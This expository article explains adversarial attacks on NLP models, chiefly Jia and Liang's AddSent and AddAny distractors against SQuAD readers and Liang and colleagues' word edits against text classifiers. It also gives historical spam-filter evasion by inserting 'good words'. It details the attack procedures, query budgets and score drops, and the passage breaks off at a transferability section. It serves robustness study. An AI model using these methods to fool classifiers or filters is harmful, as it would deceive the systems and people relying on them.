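# Rule-based word substitution and insertion attacks on reading comprehension and text classification models

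## Reading comprehension tests, text classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although a person would still give the correct answer. An easy way to make one from text is to follow rules for replacing, misspelling or inserting words, or for adding a whole sentence. Two papers from 2017 showed that such edits could cause errors in neural networks with high test scores. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, presented that year at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to the passages of a question-answering test. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Bin Liang, Hongcheng Li and colleagues (2017) edited short texts so that classifiers assigned them to the wrong category. They posted the paper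 in April 2017, and a revised version appeared in the 2018 proceedings of IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. Percy Liang works at Stanford, and Bin Liang at Renmin University of China in Beijing.

### The question-answering test and its scores

Jia and Percy Liang attacked models built for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) sampled 536 English Wikipedia articles, split them into paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph, which produced 107,785 questions. The workers highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph's own words. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct span is "gravity". The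 instructions told workers to ask questions in their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from repeating the paragraph.

Two measures score a model's answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

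$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "John Elway" and the model predicts "Elway". The one predicted word is correct, so precision is 1. It covers one of the two reference words, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The exact match score for this prediction is 0. Questions in the development and test sets have at least three reference answers from different workers. Each prediction is compared with all of them and given the highest F1. The model's score is the average over all questions, usually written on a scale of 0 to 100.

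People also score below 100. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction, compared it with the others, and got 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match on the test set of the first release. The workers disagreed mostly about where the answer began or ended, rather than what it was. One might highlight "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which also gives an F1 of 0.67. The human scores usually given for version 1.1 of the dataset are 91.2 F1 and 82.3 exact match, as in the survey of benchmarks in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020).

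The best model in the 2016 paper, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached 51.0 F1. By mid-2017 the best system had reached 84.7, 6.5 points below the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that this gap reflected the real difference between the systems and human readers. The logistic regression's results already gave some reason for doubt. Despite its low F1, it chose the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, and most of the remaining difficulty was in finding the right span within that sentence.

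### The classifiers

A text classifier takes in a text and outputs one number for each category it can assign. The final step of a typical neural classifier, the softmax function, turns raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These numbers serve as the model's confidence in each category, and the category with the highest confidence becomes the label. Anyone who can see the confidences can tell whether an edit has moved the text closer to a different label before the label changes.

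Bin Liang and colleagues attacked two networks of this kind. One, introduced by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, works on single characters, with no list of words. It encodes each character as a row of 70 numbers, one per symbol in its alphabet, with a 1 for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. The network takes up to 1,014 characters and passes them through six convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, and then three layers that combine the results.

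The other network, from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), works on words and has a single convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer detects a pattern across three, four or five consecutive words, and the network keeps only the filter's highest value in the sentence. A single strongly worded phrase can therefore determine that value, wherever the phrase appears.

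Kim's network represents each word as a word vector, a list of 300 numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text. The Skip-gram method, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues extended in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), adjusts each word's vector to predict the words nearby. Words that occur in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. In the vectors Kim used, which were trained on 100 billion words of Google News, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" until further training on movie reviews changed it to "terrible".

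| Dataset | Texts | Categories | Network | Accuracy in the network's original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 560,000 training and 70,000 test summaries of Wikipedia articles | 14, such as Company, Building and Film | Character-level | About 98% |
| MR | 10,662 one-sentence movie reviews | Positive, negative | Word-level | About 81% |
| CR | 3,775 customer reviews of products | Positive, negative | Word-level | 84–85% |
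| MPQA | 10,606 opinion phrases, three words long on average | Two | Word-level | About 89% |

Kim describes the MPQA task as telling positive from negative opinions, whereas Bin Liang and colleagues give its labels as "Objective" and "Subjective".

On DBpedia, Zhang and colleagues also tested a linear classifier whose only input was how often each sequence of one to five words occurs. Its error rate was 1.31%, lower than the 1.55% of their best character-level network. Telling companies from buildings in this dataset evidently takes little more than spotting typical phrases, so a network's 98% score is weak evidence that it does anything more.

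### Evading spam filters before 2017

People with something to sell were altering text to get past classifiers long before 2017. Early spam filters often used naive Bayes, a method that adds up evidence word by word:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

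Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the message, typically the presence of some word. A word more common in legitimate mail contributes a negative term, so a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add such words until the total falls below the filter's threshold. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) reported in *Adversarial Classification* that spammers did this and also broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game in which the spammer loses utility with each change and gains utility when a message is delivered. Changes are penalised because a message edited too heavily no longer sells the product.

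Their spammer knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed an attacker who could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled by hand. With a dictionary's worth of words to choose from, the attacker changed a median of 23 words to get a message past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past the maximum entropy filter, which sets word weights differently.

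Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well inserting words works on its own. Without any feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum entropy filter by adding 150 words or fewer, if the words were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. Random dictionary words backfired, since so much spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was no safer against attack. It gave some words much larger weights, which a well-informed attacker could exploit.

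### Adversarial images, and why text is harder

Interest in adversarial examples for neural networks began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that altering an image too slightly for a person to see could change the label a network gave it. They coined the term "adversarial examples". Other networks, including some trained on different data, also mislabeled many of the altered images.

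Attackers usually find such changes with the gradient. A network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each number in the calculation rose slightly. Training uses it to adjust the network's internal weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises. This is a "white-box" attack because it requires access to the model's internals, whereas a "black-box" attack uses only the model's outputs.

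Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. The method changes every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, it made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

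Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small steps suffice because they add up. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, steps of 0.007 shift it by 7. They compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village" because such classifiers work well on natural data but not on other inputs. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

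The method does not carry over to text because characters, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. When Bin Liang and colleagues tried it on a one-sentence description of a Suzuki motorcycle, a character-level network changed its label from Means of Transportation to Company, but the spaces had turned into letters, making the text unreadable. When they altered only the most influential characters, the result was legible but obviously damaged, with phrases such as "dual purboce".

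The deeper obstacle is that changing one word of a sentence can change its meaning, whereas an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda doesn't change what it shows. The closest textual equivalent of such a change would be a paraphrase, but Jia and Liang judged that programs could not yet paraphrase reliably enough, since most edits to a sentence alter its meaning. They left the original paragraph untouched and added a sentence to the end. In one example, the paragraph includes the fact that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the task is to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A version of the neural model BiDAF that combines several trained networks answered correctly. After they appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.", the model answered "Jeff Dean", and its F1 on the question fell from 1 to 0.

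### Accuracy under attack

To measure such failures over a whole test set, Jia and Percy Liang started from the ordinary score. Let $f$ be a model and let each test example consist of a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Standard accuracy is the average of $v$, the F1 between the model's answer and the correct one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

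An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the alteration:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

A model has a separate adversarial accuracy for each adversary, so a high score against one attack guarantees nothing about the next.

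The number is meaningful only if the adversary meets two conditions. First, the altered example must be valid, meaning that a human would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. Otherwise, an adversary could swap "Elway" for another name in the paragraph, keep the old answer key, and mark a perfect reader wrong. Second, the altered example must be close to the original, or the adversary could substitute a harder question. Jia and Liang did not define closeness formally. For images, a small enough bound on the change to each pixel nearly guarantees validity, but an added sentence keeps the example valid only if it is compatible, meaning that it does not contradict the correct answer, and a human has to check that.

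Added sentences also exploit a different weakness from the one behind adversarial images. A network that changes its label because of invisible noise is oversensitive, since the image's meaning has not changed. Jia and Percy Liang called the opposite fault overstability, where a model treats two texts as equivalent although their meanings differ. They gave the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only the first sentence answers the question of where Tesla moved in 1880, but an overstable model accepts either because most of the words match.

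Bin Liang and colleagues mostly tested for oversensitivity, since they wanted to change the classifier's label without changing the text's meaning for a human reader. Misspellings fit this aim well. The insertions fit it less well, because a new clause about a film adds meaning to an article about an aircraft, even if the article's correct category stays the same.

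## Writing a distracting sentence from the question: AddSent

AddSent, the main attack in Jia and Liang's paper, builds a distracting sentence from the question. A program copies the question, replaces some of the words, adds a made-up answer and turns the result into a statement. Crowdworkers fix errors in the statement, which is then added to the end of the passage. The question and the original text of the passage don't change.

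Attackers who replace words in a text usually try to preserve its meaning. In AddSent the replacements have to change the meaning, because otherwise the new sentence would contradict the passage. In the slides for their conference talk, Jia and Liang illustrated this with a paragraph about Huguenots settling at the Cape. The question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?", and the correct answer is 1700. A sentence claiming that the number of new Huguenot colonists declined after 1675 would give a second, conflicting answer, which a model could reasonably choose. The program therefore changed "new" to "old" and "Huguenot" to "Acadian". The resulting sentence is about different people, so 1700 remains the only correct answer. The BiDAF ensemble, which combines several networks, still answered 1675.

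### Step 1: changing the question

Jia and Liang explained the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Step 1 turns it into "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"

The two replacements come from different sources. "Domestic" is an adjective, and for nouns and adjectives the program looks up an antonym in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records which ones are opposites. "ABC" is a name and has no opposite. For names and numbers the program takes the nearest word in GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to those in Kim's classifier. These vectors came from Wikipedia text and have 100 numbers each, and the program measures the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

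$$d(u, v) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{100} (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

ABC and NBC occur in much the same surroundings, so their vectors lie close together.

The replacement should also have the same part of speech as the original word. The program tags the words of the question with CoreNLP, Stanford's toolkit for grammatical analysis. It then goes through the 100 nearest words, closest first, and takes the first one whose usual tag in the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-tagged text, matches the original word's tag. If none matches, it takes the closest word.

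These rules would often pick a useless replacement on their own, so the code includes a number of manual corrections. Many of them appear in the *MRC Sample Class* of TextFlint, a toolkit for testing the robustness of language models. Its developers borrowed heavily from the original code, though they may have changed some details. Some swaps are fixed, such as "US" to "UK", "largest" to "smallest", and "May" to "April". About thirty words never change. Some of them, such as "type", "kind" and "many", are part of how a question is phrased rather than what it is about. "Bowl" is also on the list, which fits the distractors about a "Champ Bowl", where only "Super" has changed. Another fixed swap turns "Peyton" into "Trevor", so somebody had evidently looked closely at the questions about Peyton Manning and the Super Bowl. A short list of banned replacements includes "mx2004" and a web address,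 presumably because they had turned up as the nearest neighbours of ordinary words.

The code in TextFlint also rejects a GloVe neighbour that has the same stem as the original word, since an inflection would not change the meaning. It skips any replacement that already occurs in the question. For antonyms, it uses only the first sense that WordNet lists, so a word with several meanings can receive the opposite of the wrong one. This does no harm here, because the replacement only has to change the sentence's meaning, and an ill-chosen antonym still does so.

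Some questions contain nothing that the rules can change. In those cases the program returns the example unaltered, so the model's score on it stays the same.

### Steps 2 and 3: a fake answer and a statement

For step 2, Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer by hand for each. Most types correspond to a tag from CoreNLP, either for a kind of name (person, location, organisation) or for a part of speech. A few are custom categories, such as abbreviations. The program determines the type of the correct answer and looks up the fake one. These are some of the pairs in TextFlint's version:

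| Type of the correct answer, or of the question | Fake answer |
|---|---|
| Person, or any question starting with "who" | Jeff Dean |
| Location, or any question starting with "where" | Chicago |
| Organisation | Stark Industries |
| Abbreviation | LSTM |
| Question starting with "when" | 1956 |
| Question starting with "how many" | 42 |
| Ends in a singular common noun | hamster |
| Ends in a singular proper noun | Central Park |
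| Ends in an adjective | deep |
| Anything else | aliens |

The program tries the types in order and uses the first that fits. In the ABC example, CoreNLP did not recognise the correct answer as the name of an organisation but did tag it as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park", even though a park would not have a television division. The types are mostly grammatical, and the program does not check whether the fake answer would make sense to someone who knows the subject.

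Step 3 combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. It uses about 50 handwritten rules, which work on a constituency parse, a tree that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. Each rule has a pattern for the question and a template for the statement. The ABC question matches this one, where NP stands for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase:

$$\text{what/which NP VP?} \;\rightarrow\; \text{The NP of [answer] VP.}$$

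The noun phrase is "NBC division" and the verb phrase is "handles foreign television distribution". With the fake answer, the template gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This sentence repeats four content words from the original question, "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution", but gives no information about who handles ABC's domestic distribution.

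Other rules have to rearrange the question more. To turn "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" into a statement, a rule has to put the answer in the middle, drop "did" and change "move" to "moved". Jia and Liang's slides show the program's output after Tesla was changed to Tadakatsu, 1880 to 1881 and the answer to Chicago: "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." TextFlint's template for questions of this form suggests a likely cause. It puts the answer directly after the verb, followed by whatever prepositional phrase came after the verb in the question. If the parser treats "to in 1881" as a single phrase, "to" ends up after Chicago instead of before it.

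All the steps up to this point run without human help. According to the instructions Jia and Liang published with their code, finding the nearest words for SQuAD's whole training set takes roughly an hour, the CoreNLP analysis another hour, and generating the sentences about seven minutes.

### Step 4: repair by crowdworkers

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then independently edit the raw sentence to repair it, producing up to five versions. Three other workers remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. For the Tesla question, the repaired versions included "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago."

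Jia and Liang's abstract describes the sentences as automatically generated, but this is true only of the raw ones. Up to eight people had worked on the sentences used in the main experiments. This makes the attack expensive, though no less valid as a test. When Jia and Liang later wanted altered examples for the whole training set, they left out step 4 because of the cost.

The three checkers sometimes reject every version. The program then returns the original example, just as it does when step 1 changes nothing.

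The released data shows roughly how often this happened. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, the variant that adds only one sentence per question. Unaltered rows keep their SQuAD identifier, and altered rows have an extra tag for the worker who edited the sentence. The experiments used 1,000 questions. If the files contain all 1,000 in their original form, as seems likely from the row counts, then 787 questions received a distractor and about 213 did not. On the same assumption, the checkers approved 2,560 sentences, or a little over three for each altered question.

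One altered row in Hugging Face's card shows how slight the change can be. The question is "What day was the Super Bowl played on?", the correct answer is February 7, 2016, and the passage now ends with "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991." The added sentence changes only one word from the question, replacing "Super" with "Champ", and the checkers did not fix the missing space before "1991".

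### Why the sentence goes at the end

AddSent puts the distracting sentence at the end of the passage, a choice Jia and Liang called "somewhat arbitrary". They could also have put it first, but readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic. The middle is riskier, because a new sentence there can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. One passage in their paper opens with a sentence about Peyton Manning, and the next sentence begins "He is also the oldest quarterback". If a sentence about Jeff Dean came between the two, "he" would appear to refer to Dean. The passage would then make a new and false claim, which might change the correct answer to some questions. Putting the sentence at the end avoids this problem because no text follows it.

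A model trained only on ordinary SQuAD data is about equally easy to distract anywhere in the passage. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested such a model, a stronger successor to BiDAF that scored 84.7 F1 on the ordinary development set. It scored 42.5 with the distractor at the end, 41.5 at the beginning and 40.5 at a random place. Some of the random insertions may have damaged the passage in the way just described, but that can't explain the low score at the beginning. The fixed position matters much more once a model has been trained on AddSent's own sentences, since it can then learn to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

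### Choosing the worst sentence, or a random one

After step 4 a question usually has several approved distractors. The full AddSent attack tries all of them on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. Let $S$ be the set of approved sentences for a passage $p$, question $q$ and answer $a$. With $v$ again standing for the F1 of the answer given by model $f$, AddSent adds

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in S} \; v\big((p + s, q, a), f\big)$$

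where $p + s$ is the passage with $s$ at the end. This black-box attack uses only the model's answers, not its confidence in them, and needs no more than five queries per question.

Suppose a question has three approved wordings of the distracting sentence, and the model answers correctly with two of them but picks the fake answer with the third. AddSent uses the worst result, so the F1 for that question is 0. Each additional wording therefore gives the model another chance to fail. Using the worst result also lowers the scores of human readers, who occasionally make mistakes with or without a distractor.

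AddOneSent skips the selection and adds one approved sentence at random, so the expected F1 in the example above would be 0.67. The attacker doesn't run the model or need its training data. Jia and Liang based the sentences only on the guess that existing models are overstable.

AddSent comes closer to measuring whether a model is reliably correct, but it selects sentences separately for each model, so different models may be tested on different passages. AddOneSent gives every model the same passages, so it is fairer for comparing them.

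Later users of the data have not always kept the distinction. The AddSent file contains all the candidate sentences, so finding the worst case requires running a model on every version of a question and taking the lowest score. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, count each of the 3,560 rows as a separate question in their error analysis. This measure is legitimate, but it includes the unaltered passages and is more lenient than the 2017 scores.

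### Results for sixteen models

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set, since the test set is not public. They had designed the attack while working with four systems, the single and ensemble versions of two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran it on twelve other published systems that they had not used during development. Five designs appear both as a single network and as an ensemble, so the sixteen systems cover only eleven designs. Ten are neural networks, and the other is the logistic regression from the original SQuAD paper.

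F1 averaged 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 under AddSent. Under AddOneSent, the sixteen scores averaged 46.6. The table gives the F1 of nine systems.

| Model | Used in development | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | Points lost under AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | No | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | Yes | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 45.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | No | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 32.9 |
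| Mnemonic Reader, single | No | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 31.9 |
| BiDAF, single | Yes | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | Yes | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | Yes | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 44.1 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | No | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 31.5 |
| Logistic regression | No | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 |
| *Average of all sixteen* | | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 |

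Most of the drop in F1 occurs even without picking the worst sentence. A single random distractor lowers the models' average F1 by 28.8 points, and choosing the most damaging wording lowers it by another 10.2. Readers who suspect that AddSent's worst-case scoring exaggerates the problem can use the AddOneSent column, where the models still lose more than a third of their F1.

AddSent also works on systems that played no part in its design. The twelve such systems lost about 37 points on average, so tuning the rules to BiDAF and Match-LSTM is unlikely to be the main reason the attack works. Tuning may have contributed, since the four development systems lost about 44 points on average, although both groups had almost the same average on the original passages. Some of the difference may be due to weaknesses in Match-LSTM, which did worse under attack than any other neural network.

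The attack also changed the ranking. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest ordinary score of the sixteen models, but under AddSent it scored well below the single Mnemonic Reader, which had ranked seventh on the ordinary test. Jia and Liang suspected that a layer relating distant parts of the passage to each other had helped the Mnemonic Reader. The BiDAF ensemble scored almost 11 points higher than the Dynamic Chunk Reader on the original passages but 3.6 points lower under AddSent. At least among these systems, a lead of a few points on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of which model would do better under attack.

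Combining several networks into an ensemble was a standard way to climb the SQuAD leaderboard. For the five designs tested both as single networks and as ensembles, it raised the ordinary score by 3 points on average. Under AddSent, the ensembles averaged only half a point better than the single networks, and for BiDAF and the Mnemonic Reader they were slightly worse. Voting among copies of a network doesn't help if the same sentence misleads all of them.

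The logistic regression lost the fewest points, but it also started with the lowest score. Relative to that starting score, it fell by 54%, slightly more than the average of 52%. A model with hand-designed features therefore relied on matching words, as the neural networks did.

These averages include questions that the program did not alter. If there were about 213 of these among the 1,000, and if the models did as well on them as on the rest before the attack, then they contributed about 16 points to the average of 36.4. The other 787 would have had an average F1 of about 26 under AddSent and 39 under AddOneSent. This is a rough estimate, since the questions that the rules could not handle may have been unusually easy or hard. Still, the published figures probably understate how much a distractor lowers a model's score.

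### Which words had changed

Jia and Liang read the added sentences in 100 cases where AddSent had made the BiDAF ensemble fail. AddSent had changed an entity name in 75 of them, changed a number or date in 17, and replaced a word of the question with an antonym in 33. The figures add up to more than 100 because some sentences contain several kinds of change.

Changed names dominate the 100 cases, but these are all failures, so they don't show whether changed names fool a model more often than antonyms do. That comparison also requires the same count for the model's successes. Names may dominate there too, because SQuAD's questions come from Wikipedia articles and are full of names.

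In seven of the sentences, the crowdworkers had made their own changes. One replaced "Kalven Report" from the question with "The statement Kalven cited". For another question, "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". This doesn't contain even a fake answer, since it gives no method, and the model answered "corruption".

### Where the rules break

The main problem with the raw sentences is bad grammar. Fifty rules cannot cover every way of asking a question, and a rule that fits will still produce nonsense if the parser has divided the question wrongly. Step 4 is meant to catch these errors, and it catches most of them. In another check of 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found seven minor grammatical mistakes among the approved sentences, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters," and none that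 made a sentence hard to understand.

As that sentence shows, fixing a distractor's grammar doesn't make it plausible. Another distractor puts the share of nitrogen in the atmosphere of Mars at 21.8%. A person may well disregard such a sentence just because it seems out of place, without comparing it with the question word by word. The models had little chance to learn this, because their training passages contained nothing absurd. The scores therefore show that the models failed to reject sentences that were often easy to reject, which is a more serious failing than being misled by subtle ones.

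A replacement word must change the question's meaning for the AddSent example to be valid. Rivals such as ABC and NBC lie close together in GloVe, but so do opposites and synonyms. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) gives the example of "expensive", whose neighbours in GloVe include both "cheaper" and "inexpensive". AddSent needs a rival or an opposite rather than a synonym, but the distance between vectors doesn't distinguish them, and comparing stems excludes only words that look alike.

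Among the 100 failures they checked for compatibility, Jia and Liang found one in which the added sentence contradicted the correct answer. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the sentence was still about the subject of the question. The three checkers had not rejected it. Wang and Bansal found more distractors that answer the question among the remaining errors of a model they had trained to resist the attack, but they don't say how many. Such distractors should be more common among those errors than in the data as a whole, because the model has learned to reject most distractors that don't answer the question.

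One invalid sentence in 100 failures is far too few to explain a 39-point loss. Even if the true rate were five times as high, about 95% of the BiDAF ensemble's failures under AddSent would still be real errors.

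## Searching for a distracting string of words: AddAny

AddSent can only produce the kinds of sentences its rules describe. Jia and Liang's other main attack, AddAny, has almost no rules. It adds ten words to the end of the passage, using the model's outputs to choose them one at a time. The words need not form a sentence. This attack brings a model's F1 close to zero, but it can take thousands of queries per question, and the resulting strings lower other models' F1 much less.

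*A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows an AddSent and an AddAny distractor for the same SQuAD question. The question is what "distinct quality of combustion was absent" from phlogiston theory, an obsolete account of burning, and the correct answer is "Air". Given the AddSent distractor, which states that the quality "of a engine" was present, BERT-base, the smaller version of a 2018 language model from Google, answered "engine". The AddAny string was "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent chief". Six of its ten items, counting the question marks, come from the question. This time BERT-base answered "buoyancy", a word from the original passage, so an AddAny string can cause an error without containing a fake answer.

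### The search, step by step

The program starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. It then makes up to six passes over the string, visiting the ten positions in a random order each time. At each position, the candidates are another 20 common words, drawn at random, and all the words of the question. The program runs the model with each candidate in that position, leaving the other nine words unchanged, and keeps the one that lowers the model's performance most.

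The search ends as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0, meaning it shares no word with the correct answer. If this hasn't happened after three passes, the program draws four more random strings and works on all five in the remaining passes. The extra strings give the search other places to start, since changing one word at a time can leave it stuck at a string that no single replacement makes more harmful.

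For a ten-word question there are 30 candidates per position, so one pass over one string takes 30 × 10 = 300 queries. The first three passes use one string and take up to 900 queries. The last three use five strings and take up to 4,500 more, which brings the total to 5,400. AddSent needs at most five. Testing one model on 1,000 such questions could take 5.4 million queries, although the search often stops early. Jia and Liang gave the number of queries as a reason for using a sample of SQuAD's development set rather than the whole set.

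With about 1,000 candidate words at each of ten positions, there are roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings, and even 5,400 queries cover almost none of them. The search still nearly always succeeds, so harmful strings must be fairly easy to reach by changing one word at a time.

### Why the top answer isn't enough

To compare candidates, the program needs the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. If $P_f(\hat{a} \mid p+s, q)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to answer $\hat{a}$ after string $s$ has joined the passage $p$, the search minimises the expected F1:

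$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat{a}} P_f(\hat{a} \mid p+s, q)\; F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9 and a wrong answer 0.1, so the expected F1 is 0.9. One replacement word leaves these probabilities unchanged, while another lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.7. The model answers "Prague" in both cases, so the F1 of its top answer stays at 1, and a program with access only to that answer could not identify the better word. The expected F1 falls to 0.7 with the second word, so the search keeps it. A few more such replacements may make the wrong answer more probable than "Prague".

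AddSent doesn't have this problem because it starts with complete sentences, any of which may fool the model at once. AddAny has to build up its effect gradually, and for most of the search the top answer doesn't change. It never uses the gradient, so it needs less access than the usual attacks on images. It is a black-box attack in the sense used here, although some later papers call it white-box, but it requires more detailed outputs than many systems provide. Jia and Liang ran it only on the four systems they had used during development, because some of the other twelve did not expose their probabilities.

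### Results on the four main models

Jia and Liang also tested a variant called AddCommon, which runs the same search without adding the question's words to the candidates. The table gives the F1 of each model on the same 1,000 questions.

| Model | Original | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
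| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| *Average* | 75.6 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 6.7 |

The BiDAF ensemble scored highest on the original passages and lowest under AddAny. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) later repeated the search on BERT-base, which is more accurate, and the model's F1 fell from 89.9 to 5.9.

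AddAny beats AddSent partly because it can add a string to any passage, whereas AddSent probably left about 213 of the 1,000 questions unaltered. If the four models did as well on those 213 questions as on the others before the attack, they averaged about 19 on the questions that AddSent did alter. On that estimate, AddAny beats AddSent by about 13 points where both attacks apply, rather than by 25. The rest of the difference comes from the questions that AddSent's rules don't fit.

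AddCommon lowered the average by almost 30 points, although its strings have nothing to do with the question except for any common words they share. This seems more like oversensitivity than overstability, since the model changes its answer because of ten stray words that needn't resemble anything in the passage. The search evidently finds both weaknesses, since adding the question's words lowers the average by another 39 points. Matching words therefore account for more than half of AddAny's effect.

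The two ensembles scored an average of 11.5 points higher than the single networks under AddCommon. Their advantage was only 4 points on the original passages and 1 point under AddSent. Stray words probably cause different errors in different networks, so combining the networks cancels some of the errors.

Newer language models also react to irrelevant words. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, completed statements such as "Greece is located in". Putting a single random word such as "Promotion" in front raised the model's score for that word as the answer. The correct answer's score fell slightly, by much less than is usually needed to change the output. A search like AddCommon can add up small shifts of this kind, although the experiment did not include one.

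### Do the examples fool other models?

An attacker can also take passages altered to fool one model and give them to another. Jia and Liang did this for every pair of their four main models.

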